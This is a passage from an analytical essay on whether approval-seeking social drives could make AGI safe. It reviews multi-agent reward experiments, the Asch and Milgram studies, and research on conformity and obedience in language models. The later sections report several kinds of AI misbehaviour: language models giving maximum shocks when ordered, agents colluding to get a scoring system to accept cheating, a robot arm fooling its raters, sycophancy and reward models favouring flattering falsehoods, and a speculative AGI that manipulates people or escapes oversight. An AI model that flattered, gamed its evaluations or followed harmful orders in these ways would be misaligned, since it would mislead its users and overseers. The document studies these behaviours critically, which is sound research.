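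Kismet's face detector played roughly the role that Byrnes gives to innate person detectors, but any face in front of the camera satisfied the drive, whatever the person was feeling. The trial didn't compare Kismet with a robot that lacked the drive, so it shows little more than that a very simple drive can produce behaviour people recognise as social. Breazeal left learning for later work, but she wanted the robot to learn how to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives, a goal that is harmless in a robot infant but would be alarming in an AGI.

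### A need for approval, met by a teddy bear

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed Psi, a theory of human motivation that also runs as a computer program. A Psi agent lives on a simulated island and has needs such as food, water, certainty and competence. Each need grows until the agent acts to meet it, and the agent pursues whichever need seems most important, urgent and achievable.

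In *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* (about 2000), Detje describes giving artificial agents a need for affiliation, which "legitimacy signals" would satisfy. Among people, these signals include smiles and hugs, which show someone that he is welcome in the group and can expect help. Agents would send them only when their own needs had just been met, so an agent would get signals from another by helping it. Detje expected agents to learn altruism and social norms in this way.

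He also expected trouble if a lonely agent became attached to one generous companion and a third agent then took up all of that companion's attention. The lonely agent could work out why its signals had stopped and adopt the goal of getting rid of its rival.

Detje couldn't test any of this yet, because his software could run only one agent at a time. He gave the lone agent teddy bears instead. Its need for affiliation grew by 0.0001 per unit of time, a quarter of the rate for hunger, and kissing a bear satisfied it completely. He ran each version 20 times and reported these averages:

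| | No need for affiliation | Need, no bears | Need, one bear | Need, eight bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves to another place | 113.6 | 127.9 | 138.4 | 125.2 |
| Approaches to objects | 187.0 | 154.8 | 218.5 | 238.8 |
| Switches to another motive with no need satisfied | 12.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Breakdowns | 6.75 | 6.85 | 6.40 | 6.00 |

Without bears, the new need for affiliation took control of the agent and usually stayed in control. The agent wandered from place to place and lost interest in the objects it found. With eight bears, it broke down slightly less often than an agent with no need for affiliation. Detje says these agents gained "self-confidence", so to speak, but part of the change occurred because bears gave an agent more to explore, whether or not it needed affiliation. The need by itself reduced exploration.

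The bears also show how easily a programmed need can be satisfied without the thing it is named after. A stuffed toy met this agent's need for company because a line in a text file specified that it would. Byrnes's design would have to replace that line with a circuit that recognises people and infers their feelings, and he can't yet write that circuit.

A later program, described in *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior* (2022), put Psi agents together and gave them needs for group affiliation, certainty and competence. The agents became altruistic towards their own group and tended to be hostile to the other one. According to the paper, adding a bias against outsiders made agents attack them and made each group more cohesive. This is only a simulation with settings its designers chose, but it is a warning for anyone who hopes that a need to belong will make an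 AGI friendly to everyone.

### Pride and dominance as separate settings

Joscha Bach extended Dörner's theory in an architecture called MicroPsi. As in Dörner's theory, approval from other agents satisfies an agent's need for affiliation, but a MicroPsi agent can also satisfy it with an internal signal that it gives itself when it follows its norms. This signal has the same function as pride in Byrnes's theory, where pride comes from imagined approval and needs no extra signal. A MicroPsi programmer has to add the signal and define what counts as following a norm.

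Ron Sun's architecture CLARION has a longer list of inborn social drives, based on the work of psychologists such as William James and Abraham Maslow. It includes separate drives for belonging, for recognition and for dominance. The strength of a drive is roughly

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline.

An agent that is short of recognition (a large deficit) reacts strongly to a chance of praise (the stimulus), and an agent with a high gain for recognition reacts more strongly than others. The drives then influence which explicit goals the agent adopts.

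An engineer using CLARION could set the gain and baseline for dominance to zero and leave belonging unchanged. Byrnes would like to do something similar with the drive to be feared. But the drives in CLARION are separate because Sun assumed they were. Engineers can use the architecture to study how an agent with separate drives would behave, but not to find out whether the brain's drives are separate.

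### Guilt and envy

All of this is now history, and modern experiments mostly use reinforcement learning. They often put several agents into a social dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by being selfish but everyone does badly if they all are. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used two such games, each with five agents on a grid:

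- In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Waste builds up in a river, and apples stop growing if there is too much of it. Someone has to leave the orchard and clean, which earns nothing.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. If the agents strip an area bare, nothing ever grows there again.

In both games, an agent can fine another agent 50 points at a cost of 1 point to itself.

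Hughes and colleagues gave some agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula from behavioural economics. The reward of agent i became

u = r − (α/4) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/4) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where r is what the agent just earned, e is a running total of recent earnings that fades over time, and each sum covers the four other agents. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others and is a crude model of envy. The β term penalises it for being ahead and is a crude model of guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. For example, if one agent has a recent total of 6 and the others have 2 each, an envious agent among the others loses 5 points, while a guilty leader loses only 0.2.

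For comparison, the researchers trained agents with the same actor-critic algorithm and no social terms. These failed to find a good solution to either game. The social terms helped, but not in the same places:

| Added term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, but only if most agents have it | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

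Guilt worked in Cleanup because the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead of the others was to clean the river, which gave them more apples. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly did the cleaning. Envy worked in Harvest because the envious agent fined anyone who took too much.

This complicates Byrnes's plan to leave out spite. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since selfish agents can live off their work. The envious agents were harder to exploit, but they lost huge amounts of the group's resources to fines. In a separate two-player game, they also pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing. Byrnes hopes that sympathy for victims could motivate enforcement without such destructiveness, but the experiment included no agents with that motive.

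Hughes and colleagues say that rewarding every agent for the group's total works badly, because an agent then gets rewarded for the others' work and can learn to do nothing.

In the most informative test, the researchers delayed the guilt or envy penalty, and its benefit disappeared. Selfishness in these games brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, and a simple learner has trouble connecting the two. The social terms helped by punishing selfishness, or prompting others to punish it, when it happened. A capable planner could foresee the damage without this help and might take fewer apples, but it might also drive the other agents out of the orchard.

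### Silly rules

Enforcement is easier to learn when there is more to enforce. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had agents forage for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents struggled to work out what had made them ill. The researchers then made eating these berries taboo, meaning that other agents would punish it. In a simplified form, the immediate reward for eating one became

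reward = value of the berry − (chance of punishment × size of punishment).

Once punishment was likely enough, agents learned to avoid the poison sooner than they would have from its effects on their health.

In another version, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents in this version learned to punish and obey faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful taboo. In the middle stages of learning they also did better overall, even though they were punished for eating good food.

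This offers an answer to the reader who asked Byrnes why people punish harmless acts such as wearing the wrong clothes. Pointless rules may give a group practice in enforcing the important ones. But the researchers decided what was taboo, so the experiment doesn't explain how a group without rules would get its first one. It does show that agents can learn to enforce a rule well even if it has no merit.

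### A reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), rewarded agents for affecting what other agents do. The total reward is

α × (reward from the game) + β × (influence),

and the influence of agent i on agent j is

D[ p(aⱼ | aᵢ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ].

Here p(aⱼ | aᵢ) gives the probabilities of j's next action after what i actually did, p(aⱼ) gives the average probabilities over everything i could have done, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different the two are. Suppose Bob goes to the river half the time on average, but 90% of the time after Ana moves towards it. Her influence on him is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If he ignores her, it is 0.

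In games like Cleanup and Harvest, agents with this reward earned more as a group than strong comparison agents, which often failed to learn at all. In one version, each agent calculated its influence using its own learned model of the others. The reward therefore depended partly on the agent's internal state, so it was not behaviorist in Byrnes's sense.

But influence would be a very bad motive for an AGI. The formula rewards a threat as much as a helpful signal if both change Bob's behaviour equally. Jaques and colleagues describe influence as a social form of "empowerment", a term for an agent's control over its surroundings. Rewarding influence was useful in these games because the agents had little power over one another and needed to coordinate. Good results in a small game are therefore weak evidence that a motive is good.

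### A reward for reputation

The experiments closest to Approval Reward are about reputation. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had groups of people play Cleanup, and then trained agents with an added motive to have a good reputation. Schematically, the reward was

reward = apples + w × reputation,

where w is how much the agent cares. The comparison was between groups whose members could tell who was who and groups whose members were anonymous.

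People cooperated when they could identify each other and track reputations, but failed to organise the cleaning when they were anonymous. The artificial agents showed the same difference. Like the people, they solved the problem by taking turns at the river rather than dividing up the territory.

Nine of the ten researchers returned to the subject in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It describes a new model of reputation-based cooperation that again reproduces the gap between identifiable and anonymous groups. The researchers stress that people and agents both settled on taking turns even though other solutions were available. The agreement with human behaviour makes this stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but the shared authorship means it isn't an independent replication.

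The anonymous groups are a problem for Byrnes. If imagined approval keeps people's social motives working when nobody is watching, people in these groups should have taken some pride in cleaning the river, and enough of them should have cleaned it to keep the apples growing, but too few did. He could reply that anonymity also makes it hard to take turns, since nobody can tell whose turn it is, and that even a proud person may stop cleaning after seeing everyone else stay in the orchard. Imagined approval from strangers in an experiment may also be weak. A better test would hide only a player's own contributions and leave the group able to organise itself.

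The result is less surprising for artificial agents, because their drive was for reputation and an anonymous agent can't acquire one. An AGI with the same drive would have little reason to behave well when it was sure nobody could trace its actions.

### Knowing is not enough

A record of reputations doesn't make agents care about them. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that decide whether to pay a cost to help a partner with a known reputation. Helping makes sense if

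Δ × b > c,

where c is the cost, b is the value of being helped later, and Δ is how much a good reputation raises the chance of getting that help. The trouble is that Δ is zero until other agents have learned to help those with good reputations, so no agent has a reason to start. The study found that a reputation system alone was not enough to produce cooperation, but that it could work in combination with an intrinsic reward.

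In many models, the programmers also decide what earns a good reputation. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has reputation emerge from the agents' own judgments. This is more like human approval and would let norms change over time. It would also make the outcome depend on who does the judging.

The same gap between knowing and caring shows up in experiments on empathy. Yoshida and Man, in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), linked the simulated bodily states of different agents, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) continued this line of work. Agents of this type try to keep internal variables, such as energy, within a healthy range. In a simplified version, the reward is

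reward = d(before) − d(after),

where d is the distance from the healthy state. To couple two agents, one can add a share of the partner's distance to the agent's own:

d = d(own) + k × d(partner).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that feeding a hungry partner lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 and improves the partner's state by 0.6. The agent's reward also includes k times the partner's improvement. With k = 0, the reward for feeding the partner is −0.1, so the agent keeps its food. With k = 0.5, the reward is −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2, so the agent shares.

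The 2025 study compared agents that could see their partner's internal state with agents whose own state was coupled to it. Only the coupled agents helped. This fits Byrnes's account of sociopaths, but the result was nearly inevitable, because an agent without coupling (k = 0) gets no reward for helping, however well it understands its partner.

Another result from the study is more useful to Byrnes. In one simulation, the agents had to infer their partner's state from outward expressions, and they became helpful as they got better at this. Their inference is a tiny working version of the `read_feeling` function, although a human face is much harder to interpret than a simulated partner.

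Coupling also has the weakness of Sympathy Reward, since its formula doesn't account for whether the partner approves of the method. This did no harm in the simulation because the agents were able to help.

### Equals in a small world

Cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest also depends on the agents being equals. They have the same abilities, and any of them can fine any other. An agent that gains g points by breaking a rule, and gets fined 50 points with probability q, comes out ahead only if

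g > 50q.

If an act carries a 10% chance of a fine, it is worthwhile only if the agent gains more than 5 points from it. An agent that the others can't hit has no chance of being fined, so any gain is worthwhile and the envious agents can't deter it.

Guilt doesn't require fines, but it depends on accurate records of what each agent earned. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's recent earnings, and no agent could falsify them. An agent that could tamper with these numbers could remove its guilt without sharing any apples.

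Their agents also had little ability to scheme. They relied on outcomes and not on predictions, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about Byrnes's main worry, an agent that can foresee a correction and plan around it. The obvious next experiment is to give the same social rewards to an agent that plans ahead and can hide its actions or disable the fines, then see whether it still cleans the river.

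## What do conformity and obedience experiments say about approval-driven behavior?

If people find approval rewarding, they should sometimes go along with others even when they think the others are wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this by putting people under pressure from a group or an authority. Their experiments show that other people in the room can greatly change what someone says or does. It is much harder to tell how much of the change comes from wanting approval, because people have other reasons to go along.

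### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch asked people in a group to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others worked for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on an average of 36.8% of these trials. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. Most of the subjects' answers were therefore independent, even though the rest of the group had agreed on a wrong one.

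Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five confederates who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. Subjects made errors on 33% of those six trials but almost never when the group was right, so poor eyesight can't explain the result. Other subjects earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. Many people were evidently willing to give up a franc to agree with strangers, though fewer might have done so if the payment were larger.

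The same subjects then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across all five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader also tested the role of approval more directly. If people conform to win approval, those who want it most should conform most. But scores on a ten-item questionnaire about the need for approval didn't predict conformity in the whole sample. The need for approval had a small effect among women and none among men, and a second questionnaire added nothing. Of the traits they measured, which included intelligence and self-esteem, only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity, with more open people conforming less.

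This is discouraging for Byrnes's plan to use personality research to decide how strong to make each drive. He could reply that people often don't notice themselves imagining others' approval, so a questionnaire might miss the drive. Franzen and Mader also suspect that poor measurement may have hidden some of the relationships.

### Acceptance or information

Suppose five colleagues tell Ana that a meeting starts at three, but she remembers two. She might say "three" because she now doubts her memory. Or she might still be sure it starts at two, but say "three" to avoid being the only one who disagrees.

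In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the first kind of pressure informational influence and the second normative influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) explains that normative influence is stronger when others can see what a person does, while informational influence can change what the person privately believes.

Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which paying people for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task, to 15%, but increased it on a hard one. Informational influence helps explain the difference. When a task is hard, other people's answers are useful evidence, so someone who wants to be right has more reason to copy them.

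To separate the two influences, experimenters can compare public and private answers. Let p be the error rate when people answer in front of the group, q the rate when they hear the group but answer in secret, and r the rate when they answer alone. Then

normative part = p − q

informational part = q − r.

With hypothetical rates of 36%, 22% and 2%, the normative part would be 14 points (36 − 22) and the informational part 20 points (22 − 2), so the wish for acceptance would account for about 40% of the conformity (14 of 34 points).

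This subtraction only roughly measures the effect of approval. In Byrnes's theory, people also find imagined approval rewarding, so some of its effect should remain when they answer in secret. Franzen and Mader cite a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which people answered anonymously. When the rest of the group appeared to agree that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened, 58% of subjects agreed too, compared with 19% of people answering alone. Since nobody in the group could have blamed them for disagreeing, they either took the others' answers as evidence or cared about a reaction they would never get. Theriault and colleagues argue that people may want to match others' expectations without wanting their approval, so the extra conformity in public is ambiguous too.

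### Milgram's shocks

In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram studied pressure from an authority. He told volunteers they were helping with research on memory. Each volunteer was told, as the "teacher," to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter used prompts such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

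In the first version Milgram reported, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that five men refused to continue after the 300-volt shock and four more after the next one.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied enormously between them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results, including these:

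| Version | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Another person gives the shocks while the teacher reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
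| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to stop | 4 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions in which obedience meant continuing to the end. Of 740 people, 323 (43.6%) obeyed, well below the famous figure of about two thirds. Eight of the 14 features of the experiment they examined predicted obedience when the others stayed constant. Features of the experimenter and his relationship with the teacher mattered about as much as features of the learner and the learner's relationship with the teacher.

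In a partial replication of Milgram's experiment published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped people at 150 volts to spare them the worst of the experience. 70% were willing to go past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version (The Artful Parent, 2026). Since a substantial number of Milgram's subjects stopped later, we can't infer from Burger's figure how many people today would go to 450 volts. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another recent replication, in which people were as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

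### Why did people continue?

Milgram thought he had found a strong tendency to obey, which he suggested might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". One version of his experiment seems to support him, since most people stopped early once the experimenter had left the room.

Recent work on Milgram's recordings complicates this reading. According to PsyPost (2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the baseline. The teacher was supposed to follow a strict five-step sequence for each shock. People who eventually quit made errors in an average of 30.6% of their sequences, and people who went to the end did so significantly more often. The obedient group's most common violation was to read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he would almost certainly get it wrong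 and receive another shock.

We would expect people who were only obeying the experimenter to have followed his procedure more carefully. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, adds that everyone who was told they had no choice stopped. People may have talked over the screams to avoid thinking about them. Byrnes expects sympathy to tempt people to avoid such thoughts, but someone who just wanted to finish quickly might also have talked over the screams.

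A rival explanation is engaged followership, the idea that people help an authority because they identify with its cause. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* describes participants who were proud to have contributed to Milgram's research. To test this idea, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, had 14 professional actors develop characters and then take part in five versions of the experiment without knowing what would happen. They then interviewed the actors about how much they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Using actors allowed the researchers to restage the full experiment, but 14 people spread over five versions can't provide strong evidence.

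*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* raises two objections to engaged followership. In the version where the learner mentions heart trouble, experts estimated that teachers would identify more with him than with the experimenter, yet obedience was among the highest Milgram recorded. In a recent experiment, people obeyed just as much when they believed they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they believed they were helping science.

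Other researchers think many people didn't believe the shocks were real. Dolan (2019) reports that, in an analysis of unpublished data from Milgram's studies, people who believed the cover story tended to be more defiant. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews that 91 participants gave right after the experiment. According to The Psychologist, they found little support for engaged followership, and most participants doubted anyone had been seriously harmed. But someone who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong reason to say he never believed the shocks were real. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoids this problem by having volunteers give each other real, mildly painful shocks. Participants know the shocks are real, but an order to give a mild shock is much easier to follow.

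Approval could play a part in both obedience and engaged followership. Someone might keep giving shocks because the experimenter would be annoyed if he stopped, or because he admires scientists and takes pride in helping them. The difference matters for an AGI, since pride is supposed to motivate even when nobody is watching. In Milgram's experiment, only 9 of 40 people continued to the end after the experimenter left. Either pride in helping science was too weak to keep most people going, or they took more pride in not hurting anyone.

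### What it would mean for an AGI

Byrnes's proposed drives could produce the same pattern as Milgram's experiments. In the simplified formula for the compassion / spite circuit, another person's feeling counts more when noticing them causes more arousal. Suppose that continuing pleases the experimenter by 0.5 and distresses the learner by 0.8. The reward for continuing is then

0.5 × aₑ − 0.8 × aₗ,

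where aₑ and aₗ are the arousal that the experimenter and the learner cause. With invented values for both:

| Situation | aₑ | aₗ | Reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter present, learner in the next room | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.13 |
| Experimenter available only by phone | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.17 |
| Experimenter and learner both in the room | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.19 |

Any theory in which the experimenter and the learner pull the teacher in opposite directions could fit the same results, so this isn't evidence for Byrnes's circuit. But it does show a danger in his design. The teacher regards both people as friends in all three rows, so leaving out spite would not stop an AGI from hurting one person to please another.

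Whether a drive for approval leads people to act well or badly depends on whose approval they want. When Milgram let teachers choose the voltage, only one in 40 went to 450 volts, so few of them seem to have wanted to hurt the learner. In the baseline experiment, most teachers went that far because someone they took seriously wanted them to. An AGI that wanted its supervisors' approval could likewise be harmless under decent supervisors and dangerous under others.

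Dissent could provide some protection against harmful obedience. In Milgram's experiments, most participants stopped when two fellow teachers refused to continue or when one of two experimenters said to stop. A dissenter offers a second source of approval and shows that refusing is possible. Engineers could therefore make an AGI answerable to several people who are free to disagree openly. But a persuasive objector could also talk an AGI out of following a good rule.

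Distance also has both good and bad effects. An AGI that cared less about supervisors when they were absent would be less likely to carry out their bad orders, but also less likely to obey an order not to hurt anyone.

### Language models in a group

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes a similar experiment on 11 language models. The models answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing answers attributed to six other agents. The conformity rate was the share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong after seeing the others' answers. For the largest model in each of five families, this rate averaged 23.5% when the others were wrong from the start and 31.3% when they were wrong after being right in earlier rounds, which suggests that the models took the others' record into account.

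The highest rate, 47.2%, measures distrust more than conformity. It comes from a test in which the other agents were wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, so a model that answered wrongly was disagreeing with the group.

Dissent had mixed effects. Weng and colleagues report that conformity rose sharply when the number of agreeing agents went from five to a unanimous six, much as it does in people. But one model, Qwen2-72B, followed a wrong majority more often with a single dissenter, at a rate of 39.9% compared with about 30% without one.

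The researchers also asked two models to explain answers in which they had conformed. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in 7 of 260. These explanations are weak evidence of the real cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its answer. Asking the models to check their answers helped in some tests, but made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow agents that had earned its trust.

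Newer models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model to fill in the blank in a sentence 100 times and recorded its answers. They then asked it to choose between words, after claiming that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

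When the other participants gave a word that wasn't the model's favourite but that it sometimes produced by itself, that word's share of the model's answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. If the model never produced the word by itself but it was close in meaning to the favourite, its share rose by 30 points with ten participants. If the meaning was very different, the group had no effect.

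Asch's subjects often agreed with answers that were plainly wrong, but the language models mostly followed the group when choosing between two reasonable answers, as one would expect if they treated the group's answers as information. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou go further and say that social pressure has no meaningful equivalent in language models. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't compare public answers with private ones.

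Bito and colleagues tested whether language models conform more when others can see their votes. They gave six models a private preference between an apple and a banana as decoration for a room, told them that other members of the group preferred the other fruit, and asked for a vote. Neither answer was correct. In some runs they told the model that everyone would see its vote, and in others that the ballot was secret. Four of the six models conformed more in public. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly changed its votes when they were public, but conformed much more when told that its vote would count in its performance review. Telling models that they would keep working with the same people also increased conformity in most cases.

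The researchers then measured how the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the larger models, changed when they made the vote public and how it changed when they said the others had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, which suggests that the model processed the two kinds of influence differently.

### Language models under orders

In Milgram-like tests, many language models go as far as Milgram's human subjects did. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, ran 2,640 trials on 11 open models with 12 shock levels. Most models reached or came close to the highest level, often after expressing distress. The software caused part of this compliance, because it discarded refusals that didn't follow the required answer format and asked again, and the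 model might then comply.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a similar experiment in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team ran agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi 80 times, and 79% of the runs ended with a 450-volt shock. Afterwards, the agents rated the higher shocks as less moral than the lower ones. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This makes the result hard to interpret, because Milgram's experiment is among the best known in psychology and a model told to imagine being a human in it may simply reproduce the well-known outcome.

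*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that, in ordinary conversations between agents, an agent in the lower-status role was more likely to comply with an unsafe request than one in the higher-status role.

### Can the cause be approval?

A language model has no Approval Reward in Byrnes's sense, and nothing rewards it during these tests. Researchers have proposed simpler explanations for its behaviour. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, says in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models are "simply copying" the dynamics of human conversations. People in the training text defer to their bosses and vote differently in public than in private, so a model that imitates them will do the same.

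Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest an even simpler cause. A model that has pressed the button ten times may press it again because that continues the pattern, whatever the experimenter wants. In their experiment, models complied more when the researchers deleted the models' comments from the record and left only the button presses. This fits their hypothesis, but deleting the comments may also have removed the models' reasons for stopping.

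Approval could still have shaped these models earlier, when developers trained them on human ratings. That training can encourage flattery, and it might also have made the models more sensitive to being seen. Bito and colleagues tested only models that had already been through such training, but researchers could repeat the apple-and-banana vote on a model before and after it. If the difference between public and secret votes existed before the training, it would probably come from imitation, but if it appeared only afterwards, the ratings would be a likely cause.

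Agents can also join a group for reasons unrelated to approval, as a real incident shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated why. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that about 1,200 agents were involved in the wider episode and that agents worked together to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating. Agents with the same goal have a reason to cooperate even if none of them cares what the others think. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious.

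## Would an AGI that wants approval flatter and manipulate people?

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them instead of what is true or useful. An AGI that wanted its supervisor's approval would have an obvious reason to do this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines asking such an AGI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If it wants its answer to please people right away, it will aim for a plan that convinces them, and plans that wouldn't work can still convince people. He points out that experts on the subject disagree all the time, so some of them must already believe something false.

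An AGI that wanted approval in the long run would be worse, because it could get that approval by changing the people who give it. Byrnes expects such an AGI to try to take over the world and brainwash us. At the extreme, it might modify human brains so that they could feel more admiration than anyone can now.

Pride in being a helpful assistant wouldn't stop an AGI from being sycophantic either, because most people don't think of pressing a disagreement as helpful. This is one reason Byrnes prefers a truth-seeking AGI.

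A sycophantic AGI might still be useful for tasks whose results people can check, such as designing a bridge, where flattery can't make a bad design work. But Byrnes can't think of a task of this kind that would protect the world from other groups' superintelligence. He also considers having AGIs debate each other in front of a human. Ruthless debaters would all want to escape the setup. Sycophantic ones might not, but an AGI that wants a person to feel "seen and helped" has little reason to care about winning the debate.

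Byrnes has felt a mild form of this pull. He thinks of himself as unusually frank, but when talking to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong urge to please them immediately.

### Why seeming honest may come first

Byrnes doubts that engineers could stop an AGI's learning after it became honest but before it learned merely to sound honest to its supervisor, Hugh. A false answer may affect Hugh no differently from a true one until much later, if he ever finds out it was false.

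A small model shows the problem. Suppose that Hugh's approval is worth 1, and that the critic estimates the value of an answer as

V = w₁ × (sounds honest) + w₂ × (is honest),

where each bracket is 1 or 0. As long as every answer that sounds honest is also honest, any w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 will fit. Then the AGI gives a true answer that sounds evasive, and Hugh disapproves, so w₂ has to be 0. If it tells a convincing lie and Hugh approves, w₁ has to be 1. Engineers would have to stop the learning before either of these things happened, and even a completely honest AGI will sometimes give a true answer that sounds bad.

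The model describes an agent that learns only from Hugh's visible reactions. It leaves out reward from imagined approval, which could keep w₂ above 0.

### Language models and their raters

Language models tuned on human ratings are the closest real case. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. They sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%. When users credited famous poems to the wrong poets,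 the assistants frequently went along with the mistake, even though they could name the real poets when asked.

To find out whether ratings were responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers with 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the effects were small. No feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers when other things were equal.

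The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with it over a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the agreeing answers, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections explained nothing. The agreeing answers usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters mostly preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, and some found a false answer convincing.

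A system can learn to mislead raters without any concept of deception. A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* brought up a well-known early example. People rated videos of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object, and the arm learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

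In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI attributed such failures to training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of what users liked, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. This is close to what Byrnes predicts for an AGI that wants immediate approval.

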